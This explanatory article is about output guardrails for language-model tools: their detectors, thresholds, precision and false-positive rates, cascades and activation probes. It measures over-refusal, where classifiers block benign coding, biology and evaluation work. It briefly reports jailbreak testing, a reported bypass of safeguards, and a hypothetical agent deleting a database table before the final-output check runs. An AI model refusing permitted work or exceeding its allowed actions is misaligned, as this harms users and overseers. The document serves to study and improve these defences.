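# Output guardrails for tools built on language models, and how to measure their precision

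## What an output guardrail is and how its errors are counted

An output guardrail is an automatic check on a language model's output before it reaches its destination, such as a person reading a chat window, a codebase or a live system that the model can operate. The guardrail lets the output through, changes it or stops it. Companies that sell access to models run guardrails on their own services, largely to keep the models from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Businesses that build on those models add their own, for instance to keep a customer's card number out of a reply. Guardrails sometimes miss outputs that they should stop, and sometimes stop outputs that are fine. Measuring the wrongful stops is complicated because people call several different numbers "the error rate".

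A guardrail has three parts. The detector reads an output and returns a score or a verdict. The threshold is the score above which the detector flags the output, meaning it judges that the output should not pass as it stands. The response is what the system does next, such as blocking the output, masking part of it, asking a person, or handing the request to a less capable model (a fallback). OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), a tutorial that builds an assistant for a private equity firm, keeps these parts in separate settings. Its detector for off-topic requests triggers at a confidence of 0.7, and a developer can change that number without changing the detector. A switch in its check for personal data sets the response. When the switch is on, the system blocks any reply that contains an email address; when it is off, the system masks the address and sends the rest.

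### Where a check can sit

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to find out why a nightly billing job keeps failing and fix it. An input check can screen the request before it reaches the model. The assistant then gathers material, such as log files, source code and perhaps a web page. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation of an open-source guardrail library, treats checks on retrieved documents as a separate stage. Anthropic's checks on its Fable models, the most capable it offers to the general public, cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Content that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns.

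Once the model starts writing, a check can follow the text as it appears and cut it off partway. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers (here, smaller AI systems that sort text into allowed and not allowed) that do this, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text. The system can instead check the whole answer before showing any of it. OpenAI's guardrail library offers both arrangements and labels them "fast" and "slow". On its own service, OpenAI sometimes pauses a response while an additional check runs, then either continues it or displays a notice that the content can't be shown.

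Last, the assistant may try to act, for example by editing the billing script or restarting the job. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes automatic checks around such tool calls and recommends that a person approve sensitive ones, such as shell commands and cancellations, before they run. An output guardrail does not automatically cover these actions. In OpenAI's kit for building agents, it runs only for the agent that produces the final output. If the billing assistant passes the repair to a second agent, which deletes a database table and returns a summary, a guardrail on the final answer runs only after the table has been deleted.

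Strictly speaking, an output guardrail checks text as the model generates it, the finished answer, or a proposed action. Input checks still affect the evidence because vendors often combine the two. For example, Anthropic's classifiers check both user requests and model outputs, and the company's figure for how often they fire covers both.

### A guardrail is not the model's own refusal

A model can also decline a request because its developer trained it to. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a study by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes training, which shapes the model's own behavior, from guardrails, which are external filters that an operator can change without changing the model. Many services use both. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes training to refuse plainly malicious requests, such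 as stealing credentials, and classifiers that send suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

A response cut off by a guardrail and a refusal from the model itself can look identical to the user, but they look different in the logs. Anthropic's API attaches a special stop reason to a response that a classifier cut off, whereas the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. Counting only the stop reason will therefore miss all of the model's own refusals, while searching replies for apologies will wrongly count those refusals as guardrail blocks.

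A model's refusal counts as an output like any other, and the guardrail should normally let it pass. If the model refuses a harmless request, the fault lies in its training, and the refusal does not count as a false positive for the guardrail.

A model's own refusals also make it harder to judge how good an output filter is. Unit 42 ran 123 jailbreak prompts, meaning prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, through three unnamed commercial platforms. The output filters blocked two replies on one platform, one on another and none on the third. These counts are low partly because the model often refused on its own, which left the filter nothing to block, but Unit 42 also found harmful replies that the filters missed. The tests ended before March 10, 2025, so the results describe older products.

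### Counting the errors

Take an invented guardrail that reads 10,000 outputs, 100 of them unacceptable.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable output | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Acceptable output | 210 (false positives) | 9,690 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

A false positive is an output that the guardrail flagged but should have passed. A false negative is an output that it passed but should have stopped. Five measures can be calculated from these two counts and the counts of true positives and true negatives.

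| Measure | What it gives | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all outputs that the guardrail should stop | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
| Flag rate | Share of all outputs that it flags, rightly or wrongly | 300 / 10,000 | 3% |
| Recall | Share of unacceptable outputs that it flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of acceptable outputs that it flags | 210 / 9,900 | 2.1% |
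| Precision | Share of its flags that were right | 90 / 300 | 30% |

The false-positive rate and the precision both depend on the same 210 wrong flags. These are 2.1% of the acceptable outputs but 70% of all flags, so the precision is 30%. A vendor who advertises "about 2% false positives" and a customer who complains that most blocks are wrong may both be describing this guardrail correctly. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is even less useful, because it is 97.8% here and would be 99% for a guardrail that never flagged anything.

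Precision can also mislead on its own. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrail models, warns that a model can reach high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content. In Unit 42's tests of input filters, all set to their strictest level, Platform 1's filter blocked 65 of the 123 jailbreak prompts and one of 1,000 harmless prompts, for a precision of 98% and a recall of 53%. Platform 3's filter blocked 114 of the jailbreaks, a recall of 93%, but it also blocked 131 harmless prompts, so its precision was only 47%. Neither precision would carry over to a live service, because about one in nine test prompts was an attack and precision falls as attacks become rarer.

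### A low flag rate can hide low precision

The flag rate is the easiest of these numbers to get, because nobody has to judge whether each flag was right, and it is also the one companies tend to publish. OpenAI expected its rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex requests to affect "a very small portion of traffic". When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

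Such a figure sets an upper limit on wrong flags, since a guardrail that flags 3% of outputs cannot wrongly flag more than 3% of them. But most of the flags can still be mistakes, as seven in ten are for the invented guardrail above, which also flags 3% of outputs. An average also reveals little about how the flags are spread among users. At launch, Fable 5 handed most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so a biologist could trigger the guardrail all day while the overall figure stayed under 5%. The share of sessions flagged can also differ from the share of requests flagged, because one session may contain dozens of requests.

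In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. This suggests that most of the earlier biology flags were on requests that Anthropic is now willing to let Fable answer. Anthropic has not published the precision of those flags, and the drop gives only a rough idea of it, because the company rewrote the rules about what to block as well as improving the classifier's ability to apply them.

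It also exposes a difficulty with the table, which can be filled in only after someone has sorted the outputs into acceptable and unacceptable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably benign, because this "safety margin" makes it less likely that a harmful request gets through. These flags are part of the design, but they are mistakes from the user's side, and Anthropic calls them false positives. They are also false positives under the definition above, because the output should have passed. Someone who used the classifier's intended boundary as the standard instead would calculate a much higher precision from the same traffic.

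### Two senses of precision

Precision can also be confusing because its formula is the same for different kinds of tools, but the consequences of an error are not. For a safety filter, precision is the share of blocks that were right; OpenAI's tutorial defines it as the share of blocked queries that should have been blocked. For a tool that looks for problems, such as a bug scanner, precision usually means the share of reported problems that are real. A safety filter's false positive withholds something good from the user, while a bug scanner's false positive shows them something worthless.

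Both meanings of "precision" apply when a guardrail screens the findings of such a tool, a finding being one item that the tool reports. Suppose a scanner produces 100 findings, of which 40 are real bugs, and the guardrail withholds 50 of them, 45 spurious and 5 real. The guardrail's precision is 90%, because 45 of the 50 findings it withheld were spurious. The developer sees the other 50 findings, of which 35 are real, so the precision of the displayed list is 70%, up from 40% without the guardrail. "False positive" also has two meanings here, since the guardrail's maintainer uses it for the 5 real bugs withheld and the developer uses it for the 15 spurious findings still on the list.

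*ConceptRM* (2026) presents a method for filtering the alerts of AI tools. In this paper, a false positive is a valid security warning that the filter suppresses, and the method aims for a near-zero rate of them. A reader used to bug scanners, where a false positive is a bogus alert, could easily take this to mean that hardly any bogus alerts remain.

From here on, "precision" means the share of a guardrail's flags that were right. In the discussion of which findings and factual claims to show, it instead means the share of displayed items that are real or true.

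### What false positives cost

The most direct harm from false flags is lost work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organizations that test models independently could not fully evaluate Fable 5 in June 2026 because it refused some of their prompts or routed them to a weaker model. Some of those flags may have been correct, given what such tests contain. The harm to ordinary programmers is clearer. When Anthropic trained a new classifier that month to block a reported way around its safeguards, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

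Errors can also affect requests other than the ones that triggered them. On GPT-5.6, if OpenAI's systems identify a high volume of an account's requests as potentially risky, they can temporarily run additional checks on every request from that account. A security engineer whose requests cause many false positives may then wait longer for help with a spreadsheet. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guardrails for a local language setting, reports from deployment that false positives annoy users and raise maintenance costs for operators.

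People often switch off an annoying check if they can, or approve its prompts without reading them. The best evidence for this comes from static analysis, the older practice of scanning source code for likely faults without running it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that toolmakers publish each rule's false-positive rate so that users can deactivate noisy rules that are not critical to their projects. Fable's users cannot turn off its check. They can turn off the automatic move to another model, but a blocked request then pauses the conversation.

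Distrust is harder to measure, but developers often complain about false positives. Over two-thirds of the papers reviewed in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) cite them as a recurring problem, and the review describes developers who spend hours on a reported flaw, find nothing and trust the tool less afterwards. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) also names false positives as a key reason developers distrust or avoid such tools. This distrust can extend to correct warnings. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (2026) lists high false-alarm rates among the causes of "warning fatigue", in which developers dismiss critical alerts along with the rest.

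*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study of 30 open-source Java projects in which developers never addressed 56% of the security warnings. Some of the ignored warnings may have been correct, and the same study found that developers dismissed more warnings when the descriptions were complicated or gave them little to act on. The comparison with guardrails holds best for those that warn or ask permission, since nobody can ignore an outright block.

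The survey also reports that developers would accept some missed problems in exchange for far fewer false alarms. Anthropic made the opposite choice with Fable 5, accepting many more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous requests. Both choices can be reasonable, because a missed bug usually does less harm than a missed request for help with a weapon.

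## How a detector judges a piece of text

Suppose a teacher asks an assistant for a lesson on two mistakes beginners make when building websites. The reply includes a few lines of unsafe code that pass whatever a visitor types straight into a database command and contain a made-up access key. The code is followed by a warning to students never to write anything like it, then a corrected version. A guardrail should let this lesson through, but some kinds of detector are much more likely than others to flag it.

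### Fixed rules

The simplest detector is ordinary software that compares the text with a list of patterns and returns a match or no match for each. A typical rule for payment card numbers looks for a run of 13 to 19 digits and then applies the Luhn formula, a checksum that valid card numbers satisfy. Rules for secrets such as passwords and access keys look for the prefixes that some providers put on their keys, or for long strings that look random. A word list flags any text that contains a listed term. Format checks flag output that lacks a required format, such as a reply that should be valid JSON (a standard data format) but is missing a closing bracket.

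These rules are fast and need little compute, and anyone can see why one flagged a piece of text. Their false positives come from harmless text that looks like the target. One in ten random strings of digits passes the Luhn check, so an order number can be mistaken for a card number. Programmers' tools label each change to a codebase with a long, random-looking identifier that resembles a secret. A word list that contains "kill" will flag instructions for stopping a frozen program.

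In the security lesson, the made-up key has the same format as a real one, so a secrets rule flags the reply even though a sentence in it explains that the key is fake. The rule's maintainer can add an exception for well-known example keys, but only after somebody notices the mistake.

### Small models trained on labeled examples

Many safety detectors are small language models that developers train on texts labeled safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard established this approach in 2023. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes it as a general model of roughly 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), retrained to write a verdict on a prompt or a response.

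The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a later family of detectors from the Chinese company Alibaba, with versions of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The model receives a task description, a standard list of harm categories and the conversation. It outputs a safety label and a category, such as violence or personal information. For an assistant's reply, it also labels whether the reply was a refusal. A detector that answers in words can still provide a score to compare with a threshold, because software can read the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as the next word.

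Alibaba's team trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million examples, some written or labeled by people and some synthetic. To keep the model from treating innocent words as warning signs, they created pairs of similar sentences with opposite labels, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. Such detectors still tend to misjudge harmless text that resembles the unsafe examples in their training data.

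Other apparent mistakes are disagreements about policy. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose rules apply. The team trained strict and lenient versions of the model on different mixes of examples, then applied the label wherever they disagreed. An operator can run the finished detector in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

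The choice of mode strongly affects test results. The report measures performance with F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 only when both are perfect. On ToxicChat, a test set of real questions to a chatbot, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, whose labels follow a stricter policy, it scored 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. A flag that counts as a false positive on one test could therefore count as correct on the other.

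Qwen3Guard was still competitive a year later. *Exstill* (November 2026) reports that the new detector Polyglot-DC2-Guard came within about one F1 point of Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version but trailed it on all four averages compared.

The security lesson would be a borderline case for Qwen3Guard. Its category for non-violent illegal acts includes guidance on hacking, and much of the same vocabulary appears in a lesson on how attackers exploit unsafe code. If Qwen3Guard labels the lesson "controversial", strict mode flags it and loose mode passes it.

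### Models that read a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a conventional classifier infers the policy from labeled examples without being given the policy itself, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. With the gpt-oss-safeguard models, a developer instead supplies the policy as input along with the content to classify, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a conclusion.

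In one setup, described on the Mozilla.ai documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy goes into the system message, which holds a model's standing instructions, and the detector ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a similar layout for judging the behavior of AI agents, with the material under review marked off and labeled as untrusted. This separation matters because the material may contain sentences that look like instructions to the detector.

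With this kind of detector, a developer can try to fix a recurring false positive by editing a sentence in the policy. For the security lesson, the policy might forbid working attack code but allow unsafe code that a lesson quotes in order to correct it.

Current models do not apply such exceptions reliably. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policies contained about 16 independent rules. The middle ones added exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can create one. The hardest stated the rules in invented terms, so that a model could not rely on what it already associated with danger. The detector had to name every rule the conversation broke, typically about six, and no others.

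GPT-5.5, which had the best overall score, did this in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the middle level and 12.9% at the hardest. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's success rate fell from 38.6% to 2.0% once the policies had exceptions and conditions. When the researchers asked it about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant parts of the policy, it reached 42.3% on the same policies. This suggests it can apply many individual rules but has trouble combining a long list of them.

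These figures understate how well a guardrail would do if it only had to pass or stop an output, because naming five of six broken rules counted as a failure. They also don't include a false-positive rate for harmless conversations, because the typical test conversation broke several rules. The kinds of error are more informative here than the figures. When rules were independent, models often matched keywords without checking who had made a statement or whether the text affirmed it. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as one the chatbot endorsed when the chatbot had negated it or attributed it to someone else. When rules had exceptions, models often relied on one suggestive phrase and overlooked context showing that the exception did not apply.

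A detector could easily make the first of these errors on the security lesson. If it misses the negation in "Never write code like this", it will treat the lesson as just an example of bad code. Unlike the secrets rule, the written policy at least gives the detector a reason to pass the lesson.

General-purpose models sometimes refuse to judge a text. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of the cases in SafePyramid, and the researchers left those cases out of its scores. An operator who uses such a model as a detector has to decide what happens to an output when the model returns no verdict.

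OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy, and that the model is too slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 79.3 on ToxicChat for the larger model, using a short handwritten policy. The far smaller Qwen3Guard scored slightly higher in loose mode, though the two companies ran their tests separately.

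### Classifiers trained on examples generated from rules

Developers can also write the rules first and use them to generate training examples. Anthropic does this for its Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, a treaty category that includes nerve agents.

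*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how to train a detector. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse generates questions across the constitution's categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The developers alter the examples to add variety and train a language model on the results. The version that checks outputs makes a new prediction after every token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop a reply partway through.

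The method differs from Qwen3Guard's mainly in degree, since Alibaba's team also generated some of its data from a list of forbidden categories. Deriving examples from explicit rules makes it easier to cover requests that a rule only just permits, where false positives are most likely. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a detector for prompts, focuses on these cases. Of its roughly 1.26 million examples, 47.9% are harmless prompts written to sit close to a particular rule, 35.0% are harmful, and 17.2% are ordinary harmless prompts. A classifier trained this way can still wrongly flag harmless requests near a rule if the generated examples did not cover them.

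Anthropic's first version increased the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%. The increase was probably small partly because the rules were mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few everyday questions come close to those subjects.

### Detectors that read internal activations

A detector can also examine the protected model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt and writing a reply. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for harmfulness. Running one takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Anthropic reports that probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text, and that each type catches some cases the other misses. Building a probe requires access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a closed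 model does not have.

It is harder to find out why a probe made a mistake than to find the word that triggered a word list, but test results can show which kinds of prompt it misjudges most often. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents HERALD, a detector that tracks how signs of harmful intent develop from one layer of a model to the next. Across seven sets of harmless prompts, it passed more than 98.5% on average, including every prompt in the coding and mathematics sets. It wrongly flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of the prompts in Alpaca, a set of general instructions, depending on the model it was applied to. The result on code may not extend to the security lesson, which contains descriptions of attacks as well as code.

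### What the detector is shown

A detector may see the prompt, the output, or both. With only the prompt, it has to predict how the model will respond. If a user asks how to make a bomb and the model declines, the refusal is harmless. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026) shows Qwen3Guard labeling such an exchange "Safe" because its task was to judge the reply. A detector that saw only the question would have flagged the request.

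People also seem to agree less about prompts. The Qwen3Guard report found that labels differ more between test sets for prompts than for responses. It suggests that some sets allow a borderline question on the assumption that the model will answer responsibly, while others would block the question itself.

A detector that sees only the output can miss harmful text or flag harmless text. "Leave the mixture covered overnight" could come from a bread recipe or from instructions for something dangerous. The security lesson looks worse without the request for a lesson. Anthropic replaced its separate prompt and output classifiers with one that reads each output together with its prompt. In tests by people trying to break the system, this cut successful attacks by more than half but used 50% more computing power.

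That result is about missed attacks. Li and Zhan (*Safe Responses Matter*, 2026) studied false positives more directly with a detector called OutGuard. They argue that many guardrails block too much because they react to a dangerous question even when the model would have answered it safely. OutGuard protects models that accept images as well as text, and it reads the activations that produce the answer instead of the answer's words.

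The main dataset had 2,694 pairs of text and images. Five language models sorted the answers by majority vote into 500 ordinary answers to harmless prompts, 578 refusals, 269 warnings or similarly cautious replies, and 1,347 harmful answers, the only group counted as unsafe. Li and Zhan used 2,000 examples for training and validation and kept the rest for testing. They trained a separate classifier for each layer of the protected model. Because most words in a harmful answer are harmless, each classifier learned which tokens to weigh most heavily. The researchers kept the classifiers that did well in validation and combined their votes to judge each new answer.

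The most useful comparison is with LoD, an earlier detector that also reads activations but reacts to dangerous inputs. Li and Zhan tested LoD as published, then retrained its classifier on their own data, with labels based on the answers. They also used XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions containing alarming words, and generated an image for each question.

| Protected model | Detector | Harmless answers blocked | Harmful answers missed | Harmless XSTest questions blocked |
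|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | LoD as published | 62.5% | 0.3% | 88.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | LoD retrained | 11.2% | 9.5% | 70.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | OutGuard | 7.5% | 5.5% | 58.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | LoD as published | 63.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | LoD retrained | 13.0% | 0.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | OutGuard | 6.3% | 1.2% | 63.2% |

Retraining LoD produced most of the drop in false positives on the main test. The retraining changed both the training data and the meaning of the labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of judging answers, but it comes closest to doing so. On LLaVA, the retrained detector also missed many more harmful answers.

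Much of the improvement probably comes from letting refusals through. Of the 1,347 harmless answers in the dataset, 847 (63%) were refusals or cautious replies to dangerous prompts. The published version of LoD blocked almost exactly the same share of harmless answers on LLaVA, most likely because it blocked nearly all the refusals and hardly any ordinary answers. Blocking a refusal does the user little harm, since someone who asks a dangerous question just sees the guardrail's notice instead of the model's own refusal.

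The XSTest results are a better measure of how the detectors affect legitimate users, and they are less encouraging. OutGuard blocked fewer harmless questions than its rivals but still blocked more than half, and retraining LoD made no difference on Qwen. Access to the answer does not by itself prevent these errors either. ProGuard, another detector in the comparison, examines finished outputs but still blocked 65% of the harmless answers on LLaVA.

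### Detectors that reason before deciding

Some detectors write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This is meant to help them distinguish a student who fears "bombing" a test from someone planning violence. However, *LPG* (2026) reports that detectors that reason in writing ran more than ten times slower than those that don't.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, a detector designed to reason about prompts without the delay of writing the reasoning out. It is based on ARBITER, a detector that writes three short texts about each prompt. The first makes the best case that the prompt is harmless, the second makes the best case that it is harmful, and the third weighs the two. LR-Guard instead adds 32 special tokens after the prompt, eight for the harmless reading,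 eight for the harmful reading and sixteen for the comparison. The researchers trained it so that its activations at those tokens resemble ARBITER's activations while ARBITER writes the corresponding text. LR-Guard processes all 32 tokens in one pass, which cut the time per prompt from 9.8 seconds to 0.5. A second component can turn the activations back into readable text on request.

On XSTest, LR-Guard wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts and missed 4.5% of the harmful ones, compared with 4.8% and 3.0% for ARBITER. Its false positive rate is far below OutGuard's on XSTest, even though LR-Guard checks only the prompt. The two tests are not directly comparable, because Li and Zhan added images and were protecting particular models. OutGuard's training data may also explain part of the gap, since its harmless prompts came from a collection of ordinary questions about pictures. A well-trained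 prompt detector can evidently produce few false positives on questions that only sound dangerous.

LR-Guard's low rate did not carry over to every dataset. The version tested on XSTest was trained on WildGuardMix. It wrongly flagged 6.1% of the harmless prompts in WildGuardMix's own test set but 40.1% of those in AEGIS2.0, which it had not trained on. A version trained on AEGIS2.0 wrongly flagged 16.5% of the same AEGIS2.0 prompts. Some of the first version's flags on AEGIS2.0 may reflect a different definition of harmful, but an operator whose policy resembled the AEGIS2.0 labels would still count them as mistakes.

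The reconstructed explanations also need some caution. One annotator checked 100 of them and found that the final comparison agreed with LR-Guard's verdict in 85. In the other 15, a reviewer would read an argument that did not match the verdict.

Na's experiments suggest that written reasoning does little to improve small detectors. Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter model with and without it, and the F1 scores were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When Na had a reasoning detector generate its reasoning again for the same inputs, the verdict changed on only about 5% of them, so the verdict rarely depended on the particular reasoning the detector wrote.

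The gap was much wider when false positives had to be rare. With thresholds set so that each detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, a 395-million-parameter classifier that gave only labels caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, while the reasoning detector caught 10.1%. The reasoning detector's scores bunched near 0 and 1, so moving the threshold did little to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. The two detectors also had different designs, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

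Na studied detectors of up to 3 billion parameters on fairly simple labeling tasks, and expects reasoning to be more useful when a policy has several interacting rules. Zhang and colleagues' results in *SafePyramid* support this. They compared GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort, using a score that gives credit for near misses. The extra effort made little difference with independent rules, but it raised the score by 5.5 points when rules had exceptions and conditions, and by 14.5 points when they also used invented terminology. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a detector that can adjust its effort to the case. In one mode, it gives a safe-or-unsafe verdict first, and goes on to slower reasoning only if its confidence is not high.

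## Running cheap and costly checks in sequence, while text is being written

SingGuard is a single model that uses slow reasoning only for doubtful cases. Many guardrails instead combine separate detectors, such as a secrets rule, a small safety model and a probe. The detectors' joint false-positive rate depends on how the system combines their verdicts and how often they make the same mistakes.

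### How errors combine

Suppose five detectors each flag 1% of acceptable outputs, and any one of them can block. If their errors are independent, an acceptable output has a 0.99⁵ chance of passing all five, or about 95.1%, so the guardrail wrongly blocks about 4.9% of acceptable outputs. In general, n independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of p, wrongly block a share of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

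The system can instead block an output only when two detectors both flag it. The invented guardrail from earlier flags 90 of 100 unacceptable outputs and 210 of 9,900 acceptable ones. The table gives average counts for an example that adds a second detector with the same error rates.

| Rule | Relation between errors | Unacceptable outputs flagged | Acceptable outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
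| One detector alone | – | 90 | 210 | 30% |
| Either can block | Independent | 99 | 416 | 19% |
| Both must agree | Independent | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| Either can block | Correlation of 0.5 | 94.5 | 313 | 23% |
| Both must agree | Correlation of 0.5 | 85.5 | 107 | 44% |

If the two checks make independent errors, requiring both to agree cuts recall from 90% to 81% and raises precision from 30% to 95%. Most operators would accept the lower recall for that precision, but much of the precision gain disappears when the errors are correlated.

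### When detectors make the same mistakes

Detectors trained on similar examples will probably trip over the same harmless lesson about database attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two detectors that judge the same input. They use it for missed attacks, but it works equally well for false positives:

share flagged by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

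Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detectors' false-positive rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both detectors flag exactly the same outputs. When ρ is 0.5, the agreement rule wrongly stops 107 outputs instead of 4.

Correlation has the opposite effect when any one detector can block an output, because detectors that make the same mistake block the same output. Five detectors that all flag the same 1% of acceptable outputs wrongly block 1% in total, rather than the 4.9% they would block if their errors were independent. If they also catch the same unacceptable outputs, four of the five are redundant.

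Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much false refusals overlap across seven safeguards, each tested separately on Vicuna-7B, a small and fairly old open model. They sent it 100 harmless prompts that were counterparts to harmful ones, and counted a false refusal whenever a safeguard blocked the prompt or the model itself declined to answer. The false refusal rate ranged from 8%, the same as for the unprotected model, to 39%. Sixty percent of the prompts were refused with at least one safeguard. If the refusals had been independent, this figure would have been 81%, so the safeguards refused many of the same prompts. Some of this overlap probably comes from counting the model's own refusals, which are likely to appear in every safeguard's total.

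When all seven ran together, the stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. It also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal. This is probably because two of the safeguards do more than give a verdict. One adds instructions that make the model more likely to refuse, and the other replaces the prompt with several altered copies and takes a majority vote. Both change the input to the model and the other safeguards, so the safeguards' separate verdicts don't determine the combined result.

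These rates are far above what a commercial service would tolerate, and the prompts were difficult. Even so, the results are a good reason to test a complete guardrail instead of adding up the error rates of its parts.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a detector that needs little compute on every output, and a more compute-intensive one only on the outputs the first detector flags. In the simplest version, the system blocks an output only if both detectors flag it. A false positive from the first detector alone then adds some computing time but doesn't block the user's answer, so the operator can set that detector's threshold low.

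The first detector's threshold has to be low, because the second detector checks only the outputs that the first one flags. If the first detector catches 95% of unacceptable outputs and the second confirms 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%, and improving the second detector can raise that to at most 95%.

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Alibaba. PGuard is a detector that reads the protected model's activations, and the researchers passed its flags to a separate model that reasons before deciding. On a set of jailbreak prompts and the replies to them, this second check raised precision from 95.2% to 98.3%, while recall stayed at 95.2%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the percentages would fit a test with just 62 unsafe items, in which wrong flags fell from three to one. On replies to Alpaca's ordinary instructions, the second check cut the share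 blocked from 0.215% to 0.056%.

How much a cascade saves depends on the cost of its first stage. In one of Anthropic's cascades, a smaller language model checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The smaller model cost about a third as much per exchange, so the cascade cost about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger model on everything. The smaller model accounted for roughly 77% of that cost. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that cost almost nothing.

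Google DeepMind uses a probe for this purpose. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds for detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one. A language model judges the prompts in between, about 8% of the total. This cascade had a lower error than the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. The researchers also report that a cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

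The researchers' error measure weights a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false positive on a harmless security question that resembles an attack. A company whose customers are mostly security engineers might choose different weights. The design doesn't recheck a prompt that the probe wrongly scores above the upper threshold, whereas in a simple cascade the costly detector could still clear it.

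Cascades can screen actions as well as text, as in the two-stage check that Anthropic built into its coding agent, Claude Code.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes the successor to the company's 2025 system. Both systems deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the new system, a probe screens the prompt and the reply so far in every exchange, and sends suspicious exchanges to a language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier.

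The probe is linear, which is the simplest kind. At each token, it multiplies the activations from all layers of the protected model by learned weights and adds up the results to get that token's score. The paper estimates that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Scoring every token creates many chances for a false positive. In training, Anthropic's researchers therefore averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +8. That one token would look clearly harmful on its own, but the average is −3.25, so the probe still rates the passage harmless. Harmful text should produce high scores on many tokens in a row, which would keep the average high. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight,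 because this requires storing only one number.

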